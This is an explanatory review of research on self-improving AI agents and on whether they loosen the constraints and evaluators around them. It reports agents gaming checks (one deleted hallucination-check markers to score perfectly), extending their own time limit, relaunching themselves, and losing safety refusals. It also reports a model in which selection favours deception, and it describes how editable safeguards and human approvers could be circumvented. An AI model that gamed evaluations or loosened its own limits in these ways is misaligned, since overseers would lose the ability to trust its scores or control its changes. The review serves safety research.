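The zeros for paper review make the improvement look larger than it was. The initial agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. One evolved version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, which makes about one half a more useful baseline. Compared with that, 0.710 is a real but moderate improvement.

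### Whether the ability to improve transfers

To measure a meta agent's skill separately from the task score, Zhang and colleagues introduce improvement@k, or imp@k. Start with a meta agent M and a task agent A. Let M create up to k new task agents from A and its descendants, and choose the best of them, A*, on a set of validation tasks. Then

imp@k = T(A*) − T(A)

where T is the score on hidden test tasks. M stays unchanged throughout, so the measure reflects its skill at improving other agents and not any further improvement to itself.

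The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to the new task of marking solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They allowed 50 attempts and also transferred the two halves of the program separately.

| Transferred part | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (initial agent) | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
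| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came with the meta agent, while agents transferred from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of 0.0.

The code suggests this is because the evolved hyperagents had acquired tools that are not specific to reviewing papers. One tool compared scores across versions, and another was a memory file of notes on what had worked. One note was a proposal to combine a version that had good accuracy but rejected too many papers with a more balanced one. A third tool checked for lopsided predictions. It flagged a version that accepted 99% of papers, and after a correction accuracy rose from 49% to 63%.

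Skill at fixing formats could account for part of the 0.630, since the initial agent's score of 0.0 at marking was again due to its output format. The gap nearly disappeared in a longer experiment in which the hyperagents could keep modifying themselves. After 200 rounds, runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Transfer seems to help hyperagents improve sooner rather than reach a higher final score. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

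### What a hyperagent can and cannot edit

An appendix to the paper sets out the boundary. A hyperagent can edit:

- its prompts and the code that reads the model's answers
- its tools, memory and logging
- its error handling and the order in which it does things
- how many calls it makes to the language model, and how it organizes them

The system cannot edit the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also could not edit the rule for picking parents. According to the appendix, the boundary is there for safety, to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. Agent-written code ran in a sandbox with time and memory limits and no general internet access.

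A hyperagent can edit its own logging, so an overseer can't rely on its score tracker and notes. A later version could rewrite them or stop keeping them. The researchers separately recorded prompts, tool calls, code changes and results, but a log like that is useful for oversight only if the hyperagent can't access it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the test tasks prevents direct leaks but still leaves a hyperagent able to game the tasks used during the search.

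In a preliminary experiment, they opened the rule for picking parents. It started as random choice, and the newest agent in the archive could apply its own rewritten version. In all five runs, the agents soon replaced random choice with variants of a known method, the upper confidence bound, which ranks agents by

score + c√(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1))

where n is the number of children an agent has, N is the total number of children, and c sets how strongly the search favours neglected agents. Some later versions raised c automatically when progress stalled.

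The average score across the two tasks started at 0.030 and rose to 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the self-edited rules and 0.532 with the rule that people designed. None of the differences between the three methods was statistically significant. The experiment shows that agents can write sensible selection rules, but it gives no evidence that letting them edit those rules improves on ordinary engineering. It also put the newest agent in control of the search, however badly it had scored, so one faulty agent could misdirect the search until another joined the archive.

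### Letting the evaluator change

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) includes the evaluator in the self-improvement loop. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do too.

One motive is that some tasks have no benchmark. For example, no dataset contains the correct score for a research paper that an agent has just written. But researchers can test an artificial reviewer against records of which past papers reviewers accepted, then use it to score the agents that write papers.

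The search runs in epochs. Within each epoch, one frozen evaluator scores every task agent. Meanwhile, the search creates rival evaluators and tests them on a held-out set with objective or human labels, called the "ground-truth anchor". At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the anchor. After a replacement, the system erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable. It keeps the agents and their work and rescores them as needed.

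The system compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy instead of their raw average, to avoid promoting one on a few lucky results. If an evaluator has judged S cases correctly and F incorrectly, the estimate is a low percentile of the Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes plausible values for its true accuracy. At the 5th percentile, an evaluator with 9 correct out of 10 gets about 0.64, while one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73 and ranks higher despite its lower average.

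The paper also gives a bound on mistakes. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate is within η of the true value. Then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

so a replacement can be worse than its predecessor, but only by a small amount if the estimates are accurate. The bound covers only performance on the anchor. As the agents change, they may produce work unlike anything in it, and an evaluator could get worse at judging that work while its anchor score rises.

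An additional mechanism partly addresses this. When an evaluator is replaced, the papers or code it accepted go into an adversarial pool, and later evaluators earn credit for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with AI-written and human-written papers. However, the standard for choosing evaluators now changes from one epoch to the next. Everything in the pool also counts as work that deserved rejection, so an evaluator can lose credit for accepting a good paper.

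For coding tasks, the system adds an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort passed 68.8% of hidden tasks with a standard harness. A search with a fixed evaluator raised this to 75.0%, and the Red Queen version reached 82.1%. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the gain was smaller (71.7% against 69.9%), but the search used fewer tokens. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of having a reviewer from the benefit of letting it evolve.

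For paper writing, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. A panel of AI reviewers judged the papers, so the result is weak evidence about whether human reviewers would prefer them.

Iacob and colleagues also tried changing the tasks while keeping the evaluator fixed. They used the robot problem from the hyperagent experiments and put larger obstacles in the robot's path as the search progressed. On the hidden task of learning to jump, the average score was 0.365, compared with 0.306 when the task never changed, and all five searches produced a jumping robot instead of three. Changing the tasks a system practises on can evidently help even when the system has no control over how it is scored.

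### The dispute over a fixed outer loop

Engineers have a safety reason and a scientific reason to keep the outer loop fixed. An agent that can't edit the test can't raise its score by making the test easier, and researchers can compare early and late versions of the agent only if both took the same test.

Zhang and colleagues accept these reasons but also list the fixed outer loop as a limitation of their system. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and the evaluation never changed. They propose letting the system edit the outer search and the evaluation, then the environment its code runs in, and eventually the hardware. Taken literally, the later steps would let the system edit its own sandbox.

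Iacob and colleagues worry more about evaluators that go stale, because a fixed evaluator may become less safe over time. Once most agents score close to full marks, a benchmark no longer separates good changes from useless ones. A long search is also more likely to find the benchmark's flaws. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, gamed one of its own fixed checks.

That is a good argument for replacing evaluators, but it doesn't show that the system should replace them itself. People can write a new benchmark between runs. That slows progress and adds human work, which grows as the searches get faster. The Red Queen design saves much of that work and still leaves people in control of the anchor. But an anchor can go stale too, and then people have to decide again who may change it.

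The evidence for making more of the loop editable is mixed. An editable meta agent did much better than a fixed one, but editable parent selection did not beat the human-designed rule. The evolving evaluators helped, but with an anchor that the search could not alter. All of these gains depended on some outside measure of success, so they are not evidence for making that measure editable too.

### Fixing a contract and freeing the rest

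Xue and Yang (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, propose a general rule for what an optimizer may change. People fix an "optimization contract" that covers the objective, the permitted data and operations, the budget, the evaluator and a sealed final test. The optimizer decides everything about how to pursue the objective within that contract, including which evidence to gather, what to revise, which versions to keep and when to stop.

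The test of Open-Ended Optimization used written instructions that one model follows to do tasks and another model improves. It compared the method with SkillOpt, which follows fixed stages and makes limited edits, and GEPA, which runs an evolutionary search, with all three under the same contract. With GPT-5.5 as the optimizer, Open-Ended Optimization won 12 of 14 comparisons, tied one and lost one by 0.21 percentage points.

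The model's existing knowledge doesn't explain the result. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the instructions once, without any trials, its version did worse than the open-ended search in all four settings tested, and worse than the original instructions on a set of mathematics problems.

The advantage reversed with weaker optimizers. With Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt led by 9.7 points on the mathematics problems and 3.5 points on a question-answering benchmark. Qwen3.5-4B couldn't produce a single valid action in the open-ended system. Xue and Yang conclude that a prescribed procedure is scaffolding that a capable model may no longer need. If they are right, the pressure to remove fixed procedures will grow as models improve, and it will matter more which rules people put in the contract.

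Oversight needs an outside rule that holds changes back for review, and the contract as written has none. A revision takes effect as soon as the optimizer commits it, and the optimizer chooses which saved version to return. That was harmless in an experiment on text instructions, but it would matter in an agent with access to real accounts or servers.

SkillOpt's admission rule accepts a change only if it improves the validation score. But in one of eight settings, the final instructions scored 19.6% on the sealed test, down from 21.1% for the initial instructions.

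### The systems against the four kinds of constraint

The table shows who or what controls each kind of outer constraint. The row for hyperagents describes the main experiments, in which parent selection was fixed.

| System | Measurement | Admission | Reach | Record and reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | Fixed evaluator and fixed formula for judging strategies | Every scored solution joins the database; a new strategy must pass a fixed validity test | Fixed budget; only the search strategy is editable | The database keeps all solutions and past strategies |
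| AEvo | The harness isolates the evaluator | The meta-agent can rewrite the procedure for selecting candidates | The harness limits access; written rules cover some of the rest | The harness keeps the history, but in one experiment the meta-agent copied scores into the database |
| FreeEvolve | Fixed goal and evaluation rules | The evolver decides during the search | Fixed resource limits, one declared target and two levels | The run directory keeps evaluations and traces |
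| Hyperagents | Fixed evaluator and task data | A new version joins the archive if it runs | Sandbox with time and memory limits; all of the agent's own code is editable | Researchers keep logs and the archive; the agent's own logging is editable |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Evaluators can change between epochs; the anchor is fixed | A new evaluator must beat the old one on the anchor | Fixed scoring and orchestration code; the meta-agent can request results only from the training tasks | The archive keeps agents and their work, but the system erases scores from replaced evaluators |
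| Open-Ended Optimization | Fixed evaluator and sealed final test | The optimizer decides | Fixed data access, operations and budget | The system records results and costs and keeps saved versions |

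## Why search tends to loosen constraints that lower its score

Several existing meta-evolvers can change the rules their search uses to accept candidates. If one of those rules also kept out unsafe candidates, relaxing it could raise the score. Under a few conditions, selection by score is enough to produce this change, even if the system has no goal of escaping control and does not treat the rule as a safety rule.

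### The argument, premise by premise

The conditions are:

1. The constraint binds, which means that it excludes at least one candidate that would otherwise have won.
2. The meta-evolver keeps whichever version of the search produces the highest scores.
3. The meta-evolver can edit the constraint.
4. Some of the edits it tries make the constraint looser.

If all four hold, looser versions of the constraint will tend to produce higher scores, and the meta-evolver will tend to keep them.

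The link between looser limits and higher scores is partly a matter of logic. Write A(c) for the set of candidates that pass when the limit is c. Raising the limit to c′ lets more candidates through and removes none, so A(c) is a subset of A(c′) and

best score in A(c′) ≥ best score in A(c)

Loosening a limit can never lower the best score available. If the constraint binds, loosening it far enough raises that score.

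A real search tests only some of the candidates, though. If it can test only a few, loosening a constraint might lead it to test more bad ones and score lower. Luck also affects scores. The tendency to loosen constraints therefore holds over many trials and doesn't predict the result of each edit.

Even a program that moved the limit up or down at random would satisfy the fourth premise, because some of its edits would loosen the limit and selection would keep more of those. A language model may loosen the limit sooner. If it is given a log in which the best candidate failed a safety limit, it may treat the limit as another obstacle to remove.

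The second premise holds for any design that judges by score alone, as EvoX does. The third premise is usually false of safety rules in existing systems, because researchers have kept most of those rules outside the editable region. So the argument is mainly a prediction about what would happen if people moved the rules into that region.

### Four candidates and three limits

Suppose an evolver has produced four agents, and a test outside the system measures how often each one takes an unsafe action.

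| Agent | Score | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0% |
| B | 56 | 1% |
| C | 63 | 6% |
| D | 70 | 15% |

With a 2% limit on the unsafe-action rate, A and B pass, and the search keeps B, which scores 56. A 10% limit also admits C, which scores 63, and a 20% limit admits D, which scores 70. A meta-evolver that can set the limit and is judged only on the score picks 20%. This raises the score by 14 points and the unsafe-action rate from 1% to 15%.

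If we add a check that the meta-evolver can't edit, which rejects any result with an unsafe-action rate above 2%, the limits of 10% and 20% no longer produce anything usable. The meta-evolver therefore keeps the 2% limit and its score of 56. It still chooses by score, but it can no longer raise its score by loosening the limit.

The outcome depends on whether the search can fall back on the next-best agent after a rejection. If it could, every limit would end with B and a score of 56. The meta-evolver would then not favor one limit over another, and all the protection would come from the outside check.

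Even without that check, loosening the limit doesn't always raise the score. Any limit from 1% to just below 6% leads to the selection of B, so these limits all score the same. The limit could drift from 2% to 5% without changing the result until a later round produced an agent with a score of 60 and an unsafe-action rate of 4%, which the new limit would allow and the old one would not. People who looked only at the results would have had no warning.

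### Putting safety into the score

Developers can respond by counting unsafe actions against the score. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that the Darwin Gödel Machine might discover better safeguards for itself if its evaluation criteria included safety.

Suppose each agent in the example loses λ points for each percentage point of unsafe actions. Agent A still scores 50, while B scores 56 − λ, C scores 63 − 6λ and D scores 70 − 15λ. Which agent scores highest depends on λ.

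| Penalty λ | Winner | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.78 | D | 15% |
| 0.78 to 1.4 | C | 6% |
| 1.4 to 6 | B | 1% |
| Above 6 | A | 0% |

With a penalty of 2, the search picks the same agent as it would with the 2% limit, and there is no limit to loosen. This works well when people can quantify the harm and are willing to accept more of it in exchange for enough performance, but often they aren't willing. An agent with a raw score of 100 and an unsafe-action rate of 15% would score 70 after the penalty and easily beat B, whereas the fixed 2% limit would exclude it.

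Like a limit, the penalty has to be protected from edits by the meta-evolver. If the meta-evolver can set λ and its success depends on the final score, it does best with λ = 0, which gives D all 70 points.

Even a fixed penalty depends on measuring unsafe behaviour correctly. When safety is part of the score, the search optimizes measured safety and may find ways to raise it without making the system safer.

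### The hallucination check in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues saw something like this in 2025, when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine on a reliability problem instead of coding scores. When the input grew very long, the agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using any tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

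To detect this, the agent's code wrote special markers whenever it used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model had imitated a tool call. On each of three programming tasks, an agent earned up to one point for avoiding such imitations. If it did, it could earn a second point by using tools in every call to the model. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

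The search ran for 150 rounds. One agent reached an average score of 1.67 with a partial but genuine fix. It came from a line of agents that improved the logging and tried removing imitated tool calls from the text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the markers from the logging code, so the check found nothing even though the underlying problem remained.

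The agent exploited the check without changing the researchers' scoring function. That function relied on markers that the agent's own code produced, and the agent could edit that code. In doing so, the agent broke an instruction to leave the markers alone, but no software enforced that instruction.

The case also fits the claim that selection needs no intent. A comment in the modified code describes the change as using a structured format instead of text markers, which reads like routine tidying. We can't tell from the code whether the model was trying to raise the score. Either way, the edit produced the top-scoring agent, and the Darwin Gödel Machine gives higher-scoring agents a better chance of becoming parents.

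This was a single search with three tasks, so it can't show how common such edits are. Zhang and colleagues add that gaming occurred more often when they didn't hide the checking code, but they give no counts. Hiding the code seems to help, though it didn't prevent gaming in this case.

### A time limit inside editable code

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an older case, from an early attempt to automate machine-learning research, including writing and running the code for experiments. Some experiments ran past the time limit the researchers had set. Instead of making the code faster, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

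In this case, a single agent tried to loosen a rule, the time limit, that was getting in the way of its task. This supports the fourth premise, that a language model may try a loosening edit unprompted. It provides no evidence about selection, because no evolver compared different time limits and kept the one with the best results. The paper reports that the behaviour happened "in some cases" but gives no rate.

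The same system also caused problems where no limit had been set. In one run, its code kept relaunching itself until a person had to intervene. In another, it saved a copy of its progress at every update step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. The researchers attributed these problems to minimal sandboxing.

### Measuring what selection does to risk

A search can become riskier because it proposes riskier candidates or because it keeps the riskier ones among those it proposes. Only the second is an effect of selection. To separate the two, Gong and colleagues define a "selection-induced risk shift":

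shift = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ

Here rₖ is the risk of candidate k as measured by a fixed test, qₖ is the candidate's share of the proposals, and pₖ is its share after selection. In the paper's example, two equally common proposals have harmful-action rates of 0.10 and 0.30, so the average is 0.20. If selection always keeps the second, the average rises to 0.30, a shift of +0.10.

The four invented agents have an average unsafe-action rate of 5.5%. With the original 2% limit, the search keeps B, a shift of −4.5 percentage points from that average. The shift is +0.5 points with the 10% limit and +9.5 with the 20% limit. Selection is therefore safer than picking an agent at random under the original limit, but much more dangerous under the 20% limit.

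An equation from evolutionary biology shows when to expect a positive shift. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives this result, known as the Price equation, before building a model of AI lineages. If each candidate's share grows in proportion to its score f, the selection part of the equation gives

shift = Cov(f, r) / (average f)

where Cov(f, r) is the covariance of score and risk among the proposals. Selection raises risk when riskier candidates tend to score higher and lowers it when safer ones do. In the invented pool, score and risk rise together. Copying each agent in proportion to its score would move the average unsafe-action rate from 5.5% to 6.2% in one round, a much gentler effect than always keeping the top scorer.

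So the argument depends partly on whether the riskier candidates in a given search score higher, which probably varies by task. An agent may finish more jobs if it skips a permission check, but fewer if it skips its own tests.

To measure the shift, researchers have to keep the rejected candidates and test them under the same conditions as the accepted ones. Even then, as Gong and colleagues point out, the measurement doesn't show why the search proposed risky candidates or whether accepting them caused later failures. It can also look reassuring when every proposal is risky. If they all have a harmful-action rate of 0.30, the shift is zero whichever one the search keeps.

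### A model in which selection favours deception

The shift describes one round of selection. Harris models what happens over many generations, when AI programs design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. That allocation is the program's fitness. The rule for one generation is

yₙ(t+1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, fₘ is its fitness, and Qₙₘ is the probability that it designs program n. The sum runs over all possible parents m. People control f, but the programs determine Q.

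Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. It falls if every program designs a single successor worse than itself, because selection then has nothing better to choose. Harris therefore adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which then produces only further copies. This preserves good programs even if their other descendants are bad. If fitness also has an upper bound, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any line of descent can reach or approach.

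The result about deception follows from splitting fitness into two parts:

f = f_u + f_d

Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real usefulness and one from deceiving or manipulating the people who judge it. Usefulness can contribute up to 60 points and deception up to 20, and programs can approach both maximums at once, so the highest fitness is 80. A population can't average close to 80 unless it averages close to 60 on usefulness and close to 20 on deception, so selection pushes both towards their maximums.

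The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a program can approach the maximum scores for usefulness and deception at once. Harris notes that separate upper bounds on the two scores don't guarantee this. Deception might get in the way of useful work. If the most useful program scores 60 without deceiving anyone, and the most deceptive one scores 45 for usefulness and 10 for deception, selection favours the first, by 60 points to 55.

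The model also leaves out programs that communicate, merge their code or respond to what people do. Its fitness function is fixed, whereas real evaluators would presumably change how they judged if they discovered a deception. The theorem shows that selection can produce deception under these conditions, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is in practice.

In this model, people keep control of the fitness function and nobody rewrites the rules. Deceptive programs do well because the fitness function rewards them. Under the same assumptions, the proof would also apply to other traits that increase fitness, such as ignoring a safety rule that would lower a program's score.

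Harris tentatively recommends objective tests over human judgment as the basis for reproduction, because a program gains nothing by deceiving people who don't affect its fitness. He acknowledges that reward hacking would still be possible. For example, the hallucination check in the Darwin Gödel Machine was an automatic test, and an agent got a perfect score by deleting the evidence.

### Constraints that help performance

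Some constraints can raise the score, possibly including the rule in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment that an agent must run a test before finishing. If such a rule leads to more solved tasks, removing it would lower the score, so a meta-evolver would tend to keep it.

Searches won't strip away every rule they can reach, because some constraints improve the score. Selection will tend to keep those and loosen the ones that lower it, which may well include the safety rules that people most need to protect. A rule against reading private files, for example, exists partly because reading them might help with a task, so following the rule could lower the score.

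A constraint can also lower scores now and raise them later. In the Harris model, this effect shows up in the lineage exponent, the long-run average growth rate of a program's descendants, which can be high even when the program's immediate fitness is low. Suppose two lineages start at the same size. One grows by 10% in every generation. The other has a constraint that halves it in the first generation but lets it grow by 20% in each generation after that. After five generations the first lineage is about 55% larger, but the second overtakes it in the eleventh.

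A meta-evolver would remove the constraint if it compared searches with and without it after five generations, but keep it if it waited for eleven. Short trials, such as Zhou's five-round searches, are common because long ones take more time and compute. When a constraint's benefits arrive only after the trial has ended, the trial measures only its drawbacks, so short trials make loosening more likely than a longer comparison would justify.

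### Losing safety without changing a rule

A search can also make an agent less safe when no rule blocks it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through training, memory, tools or workflows. They call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution".

In one experiment, a coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software bugs for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. The researchers then tested it on requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies, it refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4% without them, and successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. In the remaining 25%, it neither refused nor succeeded.

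The strategies came from fixing bugs, which didn't involve harmful requests, so the search did not select for preserving refusals. But nothing in the result suggests that refusing harmful requests had lowered the agent's score on bugs, so it isn't evidence that the search selected against safety. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of putting a block of coding advice in front of the model.

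Training produced a similar decline. Shao and colleagues tested models that had set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them, and every one had become less safe. When they followed two such models through 200 training steps, safety fell gradually. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer, lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

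Another of their experiments comes closer to the selection argument because it gave agents records of a shortcut succeeding. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one, a medical agent told a person who had been shot to try deep breathing. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had worked before over the user's or organization's interests in more than 60% of cases.

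That is a high rate, but the researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how often self-improvement would create a misleading memory. It shows only how those models used one, and newer models may respond differently. In all of these experiments, the agents lost safe behaviour, or failed to show it, without editing a safety rule.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to detect this kind of change while it was happening. The model Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles, with 63 tasks each in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. After each cycle, a "Goal Drift Index" compared the new answer with the first one:

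GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each term measures how far the answers have moved in one respect. The distribution term compares a set of recent answers with the original ones. The process was supposed to stop if the index passed 0.44 or if an answer met none of its constraints. If an answer broke only some constraints, the next prompt listed the violations with an instruction to fix them.

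| Task | Improvement in quality | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

The constraints stayed fixed, so the model broke rules rather than changing them. More than half of the 170 violations were fabrications, and another 48 were cases of overconfidence. The coding rules covered things like valid syntax, which a program can check exactly. Truthfulness is much harder to check, and it was the only area where the model broke its constraints. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that pressure for fluent answers may conflict with accuracy.

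The drift index is a poor measure of safety on its own. An answer that improves a lot will also move away from the first one, which raises its index, and an answer that was bad from the start can have a low index by staying the same. The researchers acknowledge the second problem. They also ran no version without the safeguards, so the experiment can't show that the safeguards kept drift down.

*SAHOO* also contains reporting errors. It gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and the size of the calibration set as both 6 and 18 tasks. It uses the same figure, 170, for the number of constraint violations and the number of times quality fell back. The paper is weak evidence about self-improvement in general, though its contrast between rules that are easy to check and rules that are hard to check is plausible.

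### How much weight the cases can bear

These cases are few and come from experiments, but a larger collection adds a little evidence. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, 16 of them new, from work by more than 100 researchers. They include systems that gamed a training signal and systems that broke constraints their developers had thought secure.

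Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Their accounts come mainly from people who were trying to do something else, which makes it less likely that the researchers created the problem by looking for it. But Dharna and colleagues chose these accounts for being surprising, without a total number of cases to compare them with. The collection can therefore show that such behaviour occurs in many kinds of machine learning, but not how often.

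None of the cases satisfies all four premises. The hallucination experiment selected by score, but the agent did not change the scoring rule. *The AI Scientist* tried to edit a limit, but no search compared the results of different limits. The safety losses in the misevolution experiments occurred without any rule change. The prediction that a meta-evolver would loosen a safety limit therefore rests mainly on the reasoning, though the cases support separate parts of it.

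The lack of a complete case is only weak evidence against the prediction, because researchers have seldom given a meta-evolver the opportunity. A sandboxed experiment could provide one safely. Gong and colleagues describe a suitable comparison, in which two copies of a system start from the same state and one part stays frozen in one of them. After h rounds, the effect of leaving that part free is

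Γ = E[g(Z_free) − g(Z_frozen)]

where Z is the state of the whole system, g is a measure of risk, and E is the average over repeated runs. The part in question could be a limit on unsafe actions, with the same outside test measuring both copies. If the unsafe-action rate rose only in the copy that could edit its limit, that would be direct evidence for the argument. If it rose equally in both, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in memory or training.

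The hyperagent experiment with an editable parent-selection rule had roughly this form, but that rule had nothing to do with safety, and the researchers compared only task scores.

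## Why a constraint the system can edit cannot bind it

The meta-evolver in the four-agent example loosened its limit because a looser limit scored higher. But no constraint in the editable region can bind the system, even one that doesn't lower its score, because each lasts only as long as the system's own edits happen to leave it unchanged.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) puts this argument into mathematical form. A hard invariant is a property that stays true whatever the system does. According to the paper's "no internal hard invariants" result, no safety rule written inside a fully self-modifying program can be one.

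### The theorem behind the result

The result concerns an idealized program that works on its own source code. In each step, the program runs a copy of itself for a limited time, evaluates what the copy did, and writes a new program that then runs in its place. With letters changed to match those used above, the step is

p′ = M(J(f(p)))

where p is the source code, f simulates it for at most T steps, J is the evaluator, M is the modifier that writes the changed code, and p′ is the next program.

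The source code has three working parts. The kernel reads the code and runs the loop, the settings determine which evaluator and modifier the kernel uses, and the payload is free space. The code also contains a compressed description of these parts, which lets the program reconstruct its own full text. A safety rule could be in any of the three parts, and the evaluator that enforces it is in the settings or the kernel.

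The theorem states that such a program can reach any source code at all in a finite number of steps, and that every program along the way can still modify itself. The proof builds a path:

1. Choose an evaluator that accepts everything, and a modifier that replaces the payload with the next entry in a list of all possible texts, shortest first.
2. Each step changes only the payload and updates the description to match, so the program keeps working.
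3. Every finite text is somewhere on the list, so the payload eventually contains the target program.
4. Switch to a modifier that outputs the target. The next program is the target.

The kernel needs more care because it does the rewriting. To avoid rewriting code that is running, the program first copies a new kernel into the payload, then changes a setting so that the new kernel takes over, and finally overwrites the old one.

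A safety rule is part of the source code, so some sequence of edits rewrites it. The evaluator could reject those edits, but it is also part of the source, so some sequence of edits rewrites the evaluator too. Only a boundary that the program can't write to can preserve the rule unconditionally.

### From a possible path to a likely one

The theorem assumes that the program can write to all of its source code and has unlimited storage and time. Its proof also uses an evaluator and modifier chosen for the proof, but by the paper's definition of a step, a program has to use the ones stored in its code. A program whose stored modifier always returns the code unchanged can never become a different program, so the theorem is false as a claim about every program running its own modifier.

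The claim does hold if it is about what a program could reach with some choice of evaluator and modifier. Zhang and colleagues come close to this reading when they remark that a stricter evaluator restricts the paths a system takes, but not the programs it could reach in principle.

Even the weaker claim means that no part of the source code is safe merely because of where it is. Whether a rule survives depends on what the modifier proposes and what the evaluator accepts.

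But a possible path may be very unlikely. Suppose each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling a safety check, independently of the other rounds. The chance that the check has been disabled is about 1% after 10 rounds, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. If the chance per round is instead one in a million, the total chance after 1,000 rounds is about 0.1%. The theorem applies equally to both cases, so people can't use it to judge how urgent the problem is.

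Many existing systems also don't meet the assumption that everything is writable. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness but not a protected core. The core rejects any edit that changes even one byte of its files, before it scores the result. Outside the system's autonomous mode, an evaluator that the agent proposes has no effect until a person approves it. The theorem doesn't apply to the protected core as long as the agent can't bypass the protection.

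### Ways around an outside boundary

An outside boundary is necessary for an unconditional guarantee, but it may not be sufficient. The program in the theorem has no tools, network connection or users, whereas a real agent often has all three. If the agent's command line can reach an account that can change the admission rule, the rule is in the editable region, even if the file is on another computer.

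Tools can also combine in ways that reviewing each one separately would miss. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, give the example of a file reader, a summarizer and an email tool. A policy may permit each of them, yet together they can move private data across a boundary that none could cross alone.

A system might also get around a constraint through the people who approve its changes. Zhang and colleagues describe human and institutional oversight as the only outside boundary now available, but their own result also allows for external software and hardware, such as a disk the program can't write to. A person can judge changes that no fixed rule anticipated, but usually has to rely on a description and some test results. If the system produced both, it can influence the decision without access to the rule. Even if it isn't trying to mislead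 anyone, its summary might leave out a deleted check because the deletion was a side effect of a larger edit.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) argues that a governance risk exists whenever a system can change the conditions behind its future actions faster than people can adequately observe. The paper draws on a few systems and a preliminary experiment, so it offers a plausible mechanism but no measure of how often human approvers fail. A human veto is still useful, and it will work better if the approver has evidence that the system didn't write and enough time to read it.

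### A check that guards itself

A check inside the system could perhaps protect itself by rejecting any rewrite that would alter its own text, since comparing two texts is easy. If every edit had to pass through this check first, the check would survive indefinitely. The system would then be unable to edit it, so it would function as an outer constraint despite being inside the system.

Such a check fails if the system can write to the file by another route, such as the command line. An edit elsewhere can also make the check useless without changing its code, as happened to the hallucination check in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A rewrite could also stop calling the check or have it inspect the wrong file.

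To close the second gap, the check would have to establish that the rewritten program will still behave safely, which is much harder than confirming that certain lines remain.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns what programs do. It states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, in finite time and for every program, whether the program has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a procedure can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

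Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, explains the difficulty using the example of a program that must never open a safe. Suppose the program first runs a calculation, then opens the safe if the calculation finishes. The program obeys the rule exactly when the calculation runs forever. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every calculation.

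In one version, the program searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, so nobody can currently certify that this program will never open the safe.

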